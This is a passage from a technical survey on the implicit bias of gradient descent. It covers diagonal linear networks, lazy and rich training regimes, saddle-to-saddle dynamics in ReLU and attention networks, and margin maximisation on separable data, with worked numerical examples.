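They derived Q by working backwards from the path, which gives x as a sinh of the accumulated slopes of the loss. Inverting that formula gives the gradient of Q, and integrating the gradient gives Q. For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so when α is large compared with x, Q is proportional to the squared Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z|·ln|z|, so as α shrinks, Q approaches ln(1/α) times the ℓ1 norm. At α = 10, Q is 0.125 for (1, 2) and 0.156 for (0, 2.5). At α = 10⁻⁶, the values are 39.8 and 34.3, so (0, 2.5) now has the smaller Q. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) calls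 this function hyperbolic entropy and treats its scale as a way to control the implicit bias.

As α shrinks, Q can approach the ℓ1 norm extremely slowly. In the problem x1 + 1.1·x2 = 5, the two features are nearly equally useful. Training from α = 10⁻⁶ ends at (0.93, 3.70), but the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 4.55). Bringing x1 below 0.01 would require an α of about 10⁻²⁹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that α must be exponentially small for Q to approximate the ℓ1 norm in every direction, but a moderately large α is enough to approximate the Euclidean norm.

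Gradient flow does not always find the interpolating weights nearest to its starting weights. In the problem with 1.1, x1 is about 0.0001 at the nearest weights but 0.93 at the weights gradient flow finds.

With three or more layers, if all the weights start equal, the endpoint still approaches the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm as α shrinks, but it gets close at a much larger α. On the same problem, with each cube starting at 10⁻⁶, a three-layer network ends with x1 at about 0.001. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this may explain why depth helped in the matrix completion experiments of Arora and colleagues.

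### Lazy and rich training

At α = 10, each weight starts at 3.16 and changes by at most about 5% during training. The model is almost linear in its weights over so short a range, so training amounts to ordinary linear regression started from zero and ends close to (1, 2). *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term lazy training for training in which a model behaves like its linearisation around the starting point. This is also called the kernel regime. In the rich regime, the initial weights are small and the important ones grow by large factors. At α = 10⁻⁶, for example, u2 grows from 0.001 to 1.58.

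Which regime generalises better depends on the true rule. Woodworth and colleagues considered a rule that uses only r of d features. The number of examples needed is proportional to r·ln d for the solution of smallest ℓ1 norm, and to d for the solution of smallest Euclidean norm. When they had barely enough examples for the ℓ1 solution, α had to be extremely small, but with slightly more examples a much larger α worked too. Small initial weights also slow training, because it starts near a saddle. They therefore expect the best results near the boundary between the regimes, and in their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initialisations were close to that boundary.

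The regime also depends on how the starting size is split between the layers. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), the sum of the squares of a feature's two weights controls the transition between regimes. Weights of 1 and 0.000001 have the same product as two weights of 0.001, but the unbalanced pair is far from the rich regime because its sum of squares is about 1. In a sparse regression experiment, balanced layers gave the best results.

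Width has a similar effect in matrix factorisation. If the two factors have an inner dimension of 10,000 and random weights with standard deviation 0.01, the entries of their product start at around 0.01, but each row of the first factor has a squared length of about 1. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the larger of these scales determines the bias when the measurements commute, and their matrix completion experiments show the same pattern. A wide factorisation can therefore be in the lazy regime even though its product starts near zero.

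All of this concerns regression. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that in classification, training for long enough reaches the rich solution whatever the scale of the initialisation.

### When a potential exists

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition under which gradient flow on the weights is a mirror flow on x. Suppose the weights move in the direction that raises x1 fastest, for a fixed time, and then in the direction that raises x2 fastest. The parameterisation is commuting if, for every pair of coordinates, the opposite order always leads to the same weights. The weights then depend only on the accumulated slope of the loss for each coordinate, as in the earlier proof for commuting measurements. Under some regularity conditions, x follows a mirror flow whose potential depends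 on the parameterisation and the starting weights, but not on the loss.

Diagonal networks meet the condition because each xᵢ has its own weights. Li, Wang and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every mirror flow of this kind arises from gradient flow on some commuting parameterisation.

Matrix factorisation doesn't meet the condition. Let X = UUᵀ, where U is the column vector (p, q). The top left entry of X is p², and the direction that raises it fastest changes only p. The off-diagonal entry is p·q, and the direction that raises it fastest mixes the two weights. Suppose the first move raises the top left entry by doubling p, and the second raises the off-diagonal entry by replacing (p, q) with (1.25p + 0.75q, 0.75p + 1.25q). Starting from (1, 1), making the first move and then the second leads to (3.25, 2.75), while the opposite order leads to (4, 2). The top left entry of X is then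 10.56 for the first order and 16 for the opposite order, although the time spent on each entry is the same.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that no potential can describe gradient flow on UUᵀ in general. Their proof lets the loss change during training, so a potential could still exist for a particular data set. The lack of a potential for the path also does not prove that the endpoint minimises no norm. The four-by-four problem of Li, Luo and Lyu is stronger evidence on that point because it has an ordinary loss and training on it has a known limit.

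Some models follow a mirror flow only in a weaker sense. *Optimization by Reparametrization* (2026) studies a predictor written as a full matrix times a vector. An earlier theorem had shown that this predictor does not follow any gradient flow, but it does follow a mirror flow if time is allowed to run at a varying speed. For regression, the endpoint is the sum of the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm and a rescaled copy of the part of the starting predictor that the data do not determine.

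### Jumps that end at the smallest ℓ1 norm

Diagonal networks learn in stages, much like the matrix models of the previous section. Pesme and Flammarion describe the whole path in the limit as α goes to 0. Each feature has a running total, which is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to xᵢ, summed over training and divided by ¼·ln(1/α). While this total is between −1 and 1, the sinh formula keeps xᵢ negligible. Once it reaches 1, xᵢ can become positive, and at −1 it can become negative. The network then jumps to the best fit these signs allow and stays there until another feature's total reaches 1 or −1.

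The following two equations, which serve as test data in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, make a good example:

x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.7·x3 = 1 and 0.5·x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.7·x4 = 0.

With time in units of ¼·ln(1/α), the procedure gives this path:

| Time of jump | Position after the jump | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
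| 4.00 | (0, 0, 1.4, 0) | 0.01 |
| 5.63 | (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) | 0 |

Every position before the last corresponds to a saddle of the loss. The second jump removes the feature the first introduced. With x1 and x3 both available, an exact fit to the two equations would need x1 = −0.4, but the tally of x1 is still at 1 and would have to fall to −1 before x1 could be negative, so the best permitted fit sets x1 to zero.

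The final solution has an ℓ1 norm of 1.63. This is the smallest possible because the final tallies meet the optimality conditions: they form a weighted sum of the rows of A, none exceeds 1 in absolute value, and wherever the solution is nonzero, the tally is 1 or −1 with the same sign. The argument is the same as for the nuclear norm when the measurements commute. This run can therefore be described correctly both as learning in stages and as minimising a norm.

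The stages are not simply greedy, unlike those of orthogonal matching pursuit, which always adds the feature most correlated with the current error and never removes one. On these equations, that method would pick x1, then x2, and end at (1.33, −0.67, 0, 0), with an ℓ1 norm of 2. Pesme and Flammarion use this difference to correct the common belief that following the direction of steepest negative curvature from one saddle leads to the next. In a diagonal network, the next jump also depends on the tallies built up at earlier saddles.

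Their theorem needs almost no assumptions about the data, but it gives no rate of convergence as α shrinks. In their experiments, the approximation worsened after each saddle. If the features are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients differ enough in size, the features appear one at a time, largest coefficient first, and none is removed.

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) relates the whole training path to the lasso, which minimises the loss plus λ times the ℓ1 norm. Training time corresponds to 1/λ, so a network stopped earlier resembles a lasso solution with a larger λ. The relation is exact if the lasso solutions change monotonically with λ, and approximate otherwise.

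### Weighted norms in deeper networks

With two layers, multiplying each feature's starting weights by a different constant does not change the ℓ1 limit, because the waiting times depend on the logarithm of the starting size. With three or more layers, it does. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* proves that as the initialisation shrinks in a fixed direction, the endpoint minimises a modified ℓ1 norm:

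Σ (tᵢ⁺·xᵢ⁺ + tᵢ⁻·xᵢ⁻),

where xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of xᵢ. The weight tᵢ⁺ measures how far feature i has to travel from its start before its coefficient becomes large and positive, and tᵢ⁻ is the corresponding distance for a negative coefficient. In a three-layer network, doubling a feature's starting weights halves both distances. If its three weights are positive and start in the ratio √2 : √2 : 1, then tᵢ⁻ is exactly three times tᵢ⁺, since the smallest weight has to pass through zero before the coefficient can become negative.

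These weights can change which features the network uses. In the four-feature example, halving the weight on x1 moves the minimum from (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) to (1, 0, 0, −0.71). Both solutions use two features, but they share only x4. The theorem also covers a broad class of two-layer models, and a simulation of one such model, initialised at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, closely matched the predicted saddles. The theorem does not cover initialisation at ordinary scales or training with finite steps.

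Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that training with small enough finite steps converges to the solution that gradient flow would have reached from a slightly different start. Their result holds for any number of layers and includes stochastic gradient descent. The effective start shifts because a finite step multiplies each weight by a factor slightly different from the exponential that gradient flow would give, and these differences add up. This shift is at most proportional to the largest step size. If the initialisation is small, the solution nearly minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm.

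Their experiments used 100 unknowns, 20 equations and a true solution with three nonzero entries. The accumulated error grew linearly with the step size, including in runs that used five examples per step. Their bound on the distance from the weighted minimum depended much more on the initialisation scale than on the step size.

### Whether a potential counts as a norm

Q depends on where training starts, so whether these results support the norm account depends on how strictly one defines that account. On a permissive reading they do, because Q is fixed before anyone sees the data, and a single data set could refute the claim that training minimises it. The strict definition of Zhang, Xu and colleagues also lets the function depend on the starting point. Anyone who knows α can find the endpoint by solving a convex problem, without simulating the training run.

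On a narrower reading, they don't, because Q is not a norm. Doubling x doubles any norm, but it multiplies Q by almost 4 when α is large, and by about 2.1 for a single coefficient of 1 when α is 10⁻⁶. The ℓ1 norm appears only in the limit of small α, and how small α has to be depends on the data, as the problem with 1.1 illustrates. Even the modified ℓ1 norm is not a norm if its weights for positive and negative coefficients differ, because it then gives x and −x different values. Woodworth and colleagues also had to solve for the path before they knew which function to propose.

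The permissive reading seems better for gradient flow, because it still gives a testable prediction for every data set. With finite steps, it holds only approximately. The weights in Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's theorem depend on the whole trajectory, so the exact function is known only after training, although the step size limits how far it can be from the function that gradient flow minimises.

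## ReLU and attention networks: the norm of the endpoint and learning in stages

The matrix factorisations and diagonal networks of the earlier sections compute linear functions of their inputs. Most practical networks contain nonlinear units, such as the ReLU neuron, which computes max(0, w·x). The neuron is active on an input x if w·x is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero, and a small change in w usually leaves the output at zero, so that training example contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. The examples that influence a neuron can therefore change during training, which never happens in linear regression.

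### A single ReLU neuron

If a neuron's output strictly increases with w·x, each label corresponds to exactly one value of w·x, and fitting the data means solving linear equations in w. Vardi and Shamir prove that gradient flow then ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, as in linear regression. A ReLU neuron, however, outputs zero for every negative value of w·x, so an example with label 0 imposes an inequality on w instead of an equation.

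Their counterexample has three inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0, where γ is zero or positive. The labels 16 and 18 force w1 = 5 and w2 = −1. The label 0 requires only that w2 + w3 is not positive, so w3 can be any number up to 1. The solution of smallest Euclidean norm is (5, −1, 0) for every γ, but gradient flow from zero ends at different values of w3:

| γ | Final w3 |
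|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

At the start, the loss falls fastest along (120, 20, 0), so w2 grows at first even though its final value is negative. While w2 + w3 is positive, the third example is active and its output is too high, so training pushes both w2 and w3 down. Once w2 has fallen far enough, the example becomes inactive, and w3 stays at the negative value it has reached.

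Suppose training always reaches a solution that minimises some function R of the weights. The points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 are solutions for every γ, but which one training reaches depends on γ, so R must have the same value at, for example, (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.04). Rotating the inputs rotates the whole path, and multiplying the labels by a constant scales it. R must therefore stay the same after a step of this relative size from any vector in any perpendicular direction. A chain of such steps can reach vectors in any direction and of increasing length. Since R is also never lower further out along a perpendicular line, it must be constant on all nonzero vectors and is therefore uninformative.

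This rules out an exact norm account, but the deviation in the example is tiny. Even at γ = 5, the norm of the trained solution is less than 0.1% above the minimum. Vardi and Shamir also prove that, from a start at zero, the norm is never more than twice the minimum if training reaches zero loss. Let w* be any solution. Under gradient flow, ½‖w − w*‖² changes at the rate

−Σ (σ(xᵢ·w) − σ(xᵢ·w*)) · σ′(xᵢ·w) · (xᵢ·w − xᵢ·w*),

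where σ is the ReLU function and σ′ its slope. Since σ never decreases, the first and last factors never have opposite signs, so w never moves away from w*. Training that starts at zero therefore ends within a distance ‖w*‖ of w*, and the length of the endpoint is at most 2‖w*‖.

If the neuron also has a trained output weight v, gradient flow keeps v² − ‖w‖² constant, so a small initialisation leads to v ≈ ‖w‖. Vardi and Shamir argue that no function of the parameters can describe any further preference among such solutions. Their argument assumes that, at γ = 5, the endpoint's third coordinate stays negative as the initialisation shrinks to zero. They support this assumption with runs using starting values down to 10⁻⁵.

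Rank minimisation is not a universal rule for ReLU networks either. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) cites a proof by Timor, Vardi and Shamir that gradient flow is not biased towards low-rank weight matrices in ReLU networks with several outputs, even with one hidden layer and few examples. Positive results therefore need assumptions about the data.

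### Orthogonal inputs and very wide networks

A two-layer ReLU network computes h(x) = Σ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x), where aⱼ is the output weight of neuron j. If |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, a condition that gradient flow preserves, neuron j contributes ‖aⱼwⱼ‖ to half the sum of the network's squared parameters.

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, prove that training finds the smallest norm for some data sets. They assume that the inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, and that the network starts with |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖. They also assume that at least one neuron with a positive output weight starts active on every example with a positive label, and at least one with a negative output weight on every example with a negative label. Except for some exceptional labels, gradient flow then reaches zero loss from any small enough initialisation.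 As the initialisation scale shrinks to zero, the endpoint approaches an interpolating solution with the smallest possible norm.

In the proof, the neurons turn before they grow. While the weights are near zero, the network's output is negligible, so each neuron rotates towards a combination of the examples on which it is active. Neurons that are active on all the positive examples align with D₊, the sum of those inputs weighted by their labels and divided by the number of examples n. They then grow exponentially at rate ‖D₊‖ and fit all the positive labels together. If D₋, the corresponding vector for the negative labels, is shorter than D₊, the network stays near a saddle until the neurons along −D₋ have grown and fitted the negative labels. The final network computes the same function as one with two neurons.

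In one experiment, a network of 60 neurons learned two perpendicular inputs, (−0.5, 1) with label −1 and (2, 1) with label 1. The second coordinate is always 1, so the network is effectively a function of one variable. D₊ is twice as long as D₋. The loss left its first plateau after about 5,000 steps and its second after about 11,000. A straight line with slope 0.8 would fit both points. The minimum-norm network matches this line between the points, but its slope is only 0.4 outside them. Half the squared norm of its parameters is 1.34, compared with about 2 for a network that computes the straight line.

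The requirement on the starting neurons is hard to meet. If 32 of 64 examples have positive labels, the probability that a random neuron has a positive output weight and is active on all 32 is 2⁻³³. The network would need about 8.6 billion neurons to contain one such neuron on average. Boursier and colleagues note that the requirement is both necessary and sufficient for reaching the smallest norm.

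### Orthogonal inputs and fewer neurons

With random starting weights, far fewer neurons are enough to fit the data. A neuron can help fit an example if it starts active on that example and its output weight has the same sign as the label, which happens with probability ¼. With 64 examples and 30 neurons, the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most 64·(¾)³⁰, or about 1%.

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, describe which solution such a network reaches. They recount two results from 2025. Dana and colleagues proved that a number of neurons proportional to ln n suffices for zero loss, and Boursier and others proved that with far fewer than about 2ⁿ neurons the limit is very unlikely to have the smallest norm. Town and colleagues add a procedure that computes the limiting endpoint without training the network:

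1. List the examples each neuron can help to fit.
2. Let the logarithm of each neuron's size grow at a rate of (1/n)·√(Σ yᵢ²), summing over the listed examples that the network has not yet fitted.
3. When the first neuron reaches ordinary size, let it fit all its remaining examples at once, and remove them from every other neuron's list.
4. Continue from the sizes the other neurons have reached, until every example is fitted.

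They prove that, as the initialisation scale goes to zero, the actual path converges to this sequence of jumps between saddles if suitable neurons exist for all examples and no two neurons tie. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the times the procedure predicted.

Suppose a network has two neurons with positive output weights and trains on 25 examples that all have label 1. Neuron A starts active on 16 examples, and neuron B on 12, including the nine that A misses. In units of 1/n, A grows at rate √16 = 4 and B at rate √12 ≈ 3.46. A therefore reaches ordinary size first and fits its 16 examples. B is then 87% of the way there, continues at rate √9 = 3, and fits the other nine. The neurons' final norms add up to 4 + 3 = 7, whereas a single neuron active on all 25 examples would have a norm of √25 = 5.

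This pattern also explains why the norm stays moderate in larger networks. A random neuron is active on about half of the remaining examples. If all n labels are 1 and each new neuron fits half of the remaining examples, the total norm is √(n/2) + √(n/4) + …, or about 2.41·√n, compared with a minimum of √n. For 64 examples, the total is about 19, compared with a minimum of 8 and with 64 if each example had its own neuron.

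Town and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cost is at most 5·(√n₊ + √n₋) times the largest absolute label value, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. This bound is within a constant factor of the minimum if the labels have similar sizes. It is looser if one label is much larger than the rest, because it depends only on the largest label's size and the number of labels of each sign. The bound also doesn't show how the cost falls towards the minimum as the network becomes wider.

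### Correlated inputs: lowest rank or smallest norm

Boursier and colleagues believed that the preference for small norms would extend beyond orthogonal data, except in degenerate cases. Chistikov and colleagues tested this idea on data labelled by a single "teacher" neuron, with every input within 45 degrees of the teacher's weight vector. They prove that gradient flow from a small initialisation reaches zero loss. Early in training, neurons with positive output weights turn towards a common direction, while those with negative output weights become inactive on every example and stop changing. The remaining neurons then grow and turn as a group until together they match the teacher. As the initialisation scale goes to zero, the remaining neurons all point in the teacher's direction, so the hidden weight matrix has rank 1.

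They also show that the rank-1 solution has the smallest norm for some data sets but not for others, and they give a condition on the angles between the data and the teacher that separates the two cases. For example, let the teacher be (0, 0, 1) and the inputs (−0.6, −0.4, 1), (0, −0.5, 1) and (0.6, −0.5, 1), so that every label is 1. Two neurons with positive output weights, whose products aⱼwⱼ are (0, −0.3, 0.85) and (−0.05, 0, 0), fit the data exactly. They output 0.97 and 0.03 on the first input, and 1 and 0 on the other two. The lengths of the two products sum to 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, so this network has a smaller norm than the teacher, whose length is 1.

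The norm can be lower because the small neuron is inactive on the third input. If both neurons were active on all three inputs, their products aⱼwⱼ would have to add up to the teacher's weight vector, and by the triangle inequality the norms of those products would total at least 1. These data meet the conditions of the convergence theorem, so gradient flow from almost any suitable start approaches the rank-1 solution rather than the lower-norm one. The two solutions also give different predictions. For the input (0, 1, 1), the teacher outputs 1 and the lower-norm network outputs 0.55.

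This is evidence against the norm account and for a preference for low rank, but only for one family of problems. The theorem also requires an initialisation scale below 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁰ for ten examples, even with the most favourable data. Training doesn't seem to need a scale this small. Chistikov and colleagues trained networks of 200 neurons by ordinary gradient descent, with scales from 16 down to about 10⁻⁸ and inputs of 4 to 1,024 dimensions. The largest angle between active neurons at the end of training shrank as the scale fell.

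### High-dimensional random inputs

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so one might expect the result for orthogonal data to hold approximately. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this for one or two neurons with fixed output weights in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. Unlike most of this work, their analysis covers gradient descent with finite steps. They prove that positive examples keep activating the positive neuron, while negative examples stop activating it after one step and never do so again. From then on, each neuron performs linear regression on the examples whose labels match its sign.

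The distance between the trained weights and the solution of smallest norm is of order √(n/‖λ‖₁), where ‖λ‖₁ is the average squared length of an input. For inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1, ‖λ‖₁ is the dimension d, so the distance falls as √(n/d). Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as remarkably close, but the distance does not shrink relative to the size of the solution as the dimension grows, because the weights also get smaller as the inputs get longer. To fit n₊ nearly perpendicular inputs with labels of 1, a positive neuron needs a weight vector of length about √(n₊/‖λ‖₁), so the relative gap is of order √(n₋/n₊).

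An example with two perpendicular inputs of squared length P, labelled 1 and −1, shows this. Suppose a positive neuron starts with tiny positive outputs on both inputs, and the step size is 1/(2P). The first step moves w·x on the negative example to about −½. The neuron is then inactive on that example, so this value never changes again, whereas the smallest-norm solution has w·x = 0 there. On the positive example, w·x converges to 1. The distance between the learned weights and the smallest-norm solution is therefore half the length of that solution, for every P. This gap comes entirely from the finite step size, and a smaller step would leave w·x on the negative example closer to zero.

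The result also depends on a special initialisation in which every neuron is active on every example. With random initialisation, a single neuron may be inactive on a positive example and never fit it. Lai and colleagues have only partial results for more than two neurons.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Saddles appear in the ReLU results for orthogonal data, in matrix factorisation and in diagonal networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) propose a common explanation in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They consider any layer that adds up the outputs of interchangeable units, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter applied across an image) or an attention head. Attention heads, which are central to transformers, each use their own weights to combine information from different positions in a sequence.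 A unit computes φ(x; u)·v, where v is its output weight and u its other weights.

The framework rests on two theorems. One is that every stationary point of a narrow network, where the gradient is zero, reappears in every wider network. Suppose a network with one neuron has reached its best fit, which still leaves some error. If we copy the neuron and give 70% of the output weight to one copy and 30% to the other, the wider network computes the same function. The gradients of its weights are equal or proportional to those of the original, so they are also zero. The stationary point usually becomes a saddle in the wider network, because the extra neuron makes it possible to reduce the error.

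The other theorem concerns invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Similarly, if one ReLU neuron's weights are a positive multiple of another's, they stay that way. If φ is zero at u = 0, a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. On such a set, a wide network behaves like a narrower one. Relaxing one of these constraints gives a path from a stationary point with h effective units to one with h + 1. Both theorems cover fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including those in ReLU networks and those inside deep networks.

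They do not show that training follows these paths. To show this, Zhang and colleagues need some weights to grow much faster than others near a saddle, and they analyse two kinds of two-layer model in which this happens. If φ is linear in u, the model is a linear network and the differences in growth rate come from the data. As in matrix factorisation with two factors, growth is fastest along the leading singular vectors, here those of the correlation between inputs and targets. All the units grow in the same direction, so the weights have low rank.

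If φ is quadratic in u, the differences come from the initial weights. One such model is linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax step that normalises the scores. A simple model of a unit's growth is dv/dt = v², which gives 1/v(t) = 1/v(0) − t. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second is only at 0.083 when the first reaches 1. If both start ten times smaller, the second is only at 0.009 when the first reaches 1. A small initial lead therefore becomes a large one, and the weights become sparse, with one large unit and many small ones.

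The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations:

| | Linear networks | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Weights during a plateau | Low rank | A few large units |
| Effect of adding units | Little change | Shorter plateaus |
| Effect of equal singular values | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

Adding heads shortens the plateaus because it brings the largest initial values closer together. Stages can also occur without small initial weights. A linear network that started with large, low-rank weights plus a small perturbation improved quickly before reaching any plateaus.

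The quadratic mechanism also helps to explain why Razin and Cohen's tensor factorisations tended towards low rank when the initial weights were small. With three indices, the model is a sum of components, each formed from three trained vectors. If the three vectors of a component have equal length s and fixed directions, s grows at the rate g·s², where g is the rate at which the loss falls as the component grows. For a constant g, this is the equation above, up to a change of time unit. Components that start slightly larger, or point in a slightly better direction, therefore outgrow the others, and few components grow at first. With four indices, the rate is g·s³, which increases the leading component's advantage.

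The argument is less complete for other models. The speed analysis covers the approach to the first saddle, and Zhang and colleagues use similar but partly heuristic reasoning for later saddles. The analysis does not cover ReLU neurons, for which they rely on simulations. Boursier and colleagues and Town and colleagues have proved part of what is missing for ReLU networks, but only for orthogonal data. The theorems about stationary points and invariant manifolds apply to softmax attention, but the speed analysis does not.

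Networks with tanh units show that simplicity early in training does not always lead to learning in stages. The tanh function is almost linear near zero, so small weights first become nearly rank 1 (the units' weights are nearly proportional to each other), as in a linear network. But the weights don't stay proportional once the nonlinearity matters, so nothing keeps the network near a one-unit solution.

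### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

In a ReLU network with L layers, the loss near zero weights is approximately a constant plus a term that scales by tᴸ when all the weights scale by t. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* uses this property to study how training leaves the saddle at the origin. If the initial weights are small enough and their overall direction settles, it does so before their size changes much. The weights then grow along a fixed line, called an escape direction.

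The main theorem concerns the fastest escape direction. In layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that does not belong to the largest one is at most

8c/(√ℓ − c)

for every ℓ above c², where c depends on the data and the escape speed. Later layers are therefore closer to rank 1, and the ReLU has less effect in them. Early layers can be different. In one example, the first weight matrix has rank 2 and all the later ones rank 1. In a two-layer ReLU network or a deep linear network, by contrast, every layer has rank close to 1 during the first escape.

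The bound is weak at realistic depths. If c is 1, it guarantees a share below 10% only after layer 6,561. The actual share may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove this. It also doesn't prove that training takes the fastest escape direction, since the weights could settle on a slower one.

For later saddles, the conjecture is that training gradually raises the bottleneck rank of the function the network computes. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number k for which the function can be written as a piecewise linear map into k dimensions followed by a piecewise linear map out of them. A network can have a low bottleneck rank even if a few layers near its input and output have a higher rank than the middle layers.

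### From stages to the final solution

When the data are orthogonal and the initial weights are vanishingly small, a theory of learning in stages can predict the endpoint completely. The procedure of Town and colleagues uses both the data and the initial weights, but it needs the weights only to determine the sign of each output weight and which examples each neuron is active on. No norm could replace this prediction from the dynamics, because two random initialisations on the same data generally lead to different solutions.

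A network that grows in stages during training is not always the simplest one that fits the data. In the problem with 25 examples, one neuron would be enough, but training from the given initialisation uses two. Greedy rank growth in matrix factorisation has the same limitation.

Knowing how many units a network uses may not be enough to determine which solution it learns. All the solutions (5, −1, s) to Vardi and Shamir's problem use a single neuron, so the count is the same for s = 0 and s = −0.2. Finding s requires working out when the third example becomes inactive, which depends on details of the path within a stage. The general framework of Zhang and colleagues predicts how complex the network is at each plateau, but not which of the equally complex solutions it reaches.

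The predictions also become less precise as the initial weights grow. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the plateaus gradually shortened as the scale increased, and the path passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales, the networks still learned functions of roughly increasing complexity. With large random weights there are generally no stages, and the final solution depends on the lazy training described in the previous section.

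## Margin maximisation in classification and its dependence on the optimiser

The norm account is strongest in classification, where the starting point can stop influencing which solution gradient descent reaches. The weights grow without limit, so their initial values can become negligible by comparison. In regression, the starting point influences which interpolating solution gradient descent reaches.

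In the simplest case, each training example has an input x and a label y of 1 or −1, and a linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of w·x. An example's score is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The data are separable if some w gives every example a positive score. The logistic loss is the sum of ln(1 + e^(−score)) over the examples.

### Why only the direction settles

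On separable data the logistic loss has no finite minimum. If w classifies every example correctly, doubling w doubles every score and lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that w grows without bound under gradient descent. At any finite w, a small step along a separating vector raises every score, so the gradient is never zero. But with a small enough step size the gradient must tend to zero, which can happen only if every score goes to infinity.

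The predictions depend only on the direction of w, and this direction does converge. Its limit maximises the ℓ2 margin, which is the smallest score divided by the Euclidean length of w. The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss, e^(−score), which nearly equals the logistic loss when scores are large. An example with score s pulls w towards yx with strength e^(−s). If one example has a score of 20 and another a score of 30, the second pulls only 0.00005 times as hard. As the scores grow, the examples with the lowest scores, called support vectors, supply almost all the gradient. Their accumulated pull eventually becomes much larger than the starting weights, so the limiting direction is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients.

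Let ŵ be the vector in this direction whose smallest score is 1. Then ŵ = Σ αₙyₙxₙ, where αₙ is positive only for examples with a score of exactly 1. For any other vector w whose scores are all at least 1,

ŵ·w = Σ αₙyₙ(xₙ·w) ≥ Σ αₙ = ŵ·ŵ,

so w cannot be shorter than ŵ. Rescaling a vector so that its smallest score is 1 leaves its margin unchanged, and the margin is then 1 divided by the vector's length. The direction with the largest margin is therefore also the direction of the smallest-norm vector that scores at least 1 on every example. Zhao accordingly gives maximum margin the role in separable classification that minimum norm has in linear regression.

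This outline assumes that the direction settles, which Soudry and colleagues prove for every separable data set and every starting point. The shape of the loss matters, however. In a follow-up paper, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), losses that fall off only polynomially did not lead to the maximum margin.

### How slowly the direction converges

The classification counterpart of the equation from the first section is a single example with input (1, 2) and label 1. Its maximum-margin direction is (1, 2). In regression, gradient descent from (2, −1) stopped at (3, 1). In classification, gradient descent from the same starting point also moves parallel to (1, 2), but it never stops, so the direction of the weights tends to (1, 2). After a million steps of size 1 on the logistic loss, the loss is about 0.0000002 and the weights are about (5.08, 5.17), still 18 degrees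 from the limiting direction. After 10¹² steps, the angle is still about 10 degrees.

Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps, w is ŵ·ln t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets. The distance between the direction of w and its limit therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Ignoring constants, 1/ln t is about 0.07 at a million steps, and halving it takes a million times as many steps. So the result of a run of ordinary length can still depend noticeably on where it started. Dividing each step by the size of the gradient gives a faster convergence rate of ln t/√t, which is about 0.014 at a million steps.

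The slow convergence gives a possible reason to continue training after the training error has reached zero. Soudry and colleagues illustrate it with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10:

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

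The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, whose loss increases. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have been too early. But the tenfold increase in training after epoch 400 reduced the error by only 0.2 percentage points, and the theorem for linear classifiers does not cover this network.

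*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects the theorem to generalisation through standard bounds, under which classifiers with a large margin predict unseen data well. As with small norms in regression, these bounds are useful only if the data allow a large margin.

### Deep networks and stationary points

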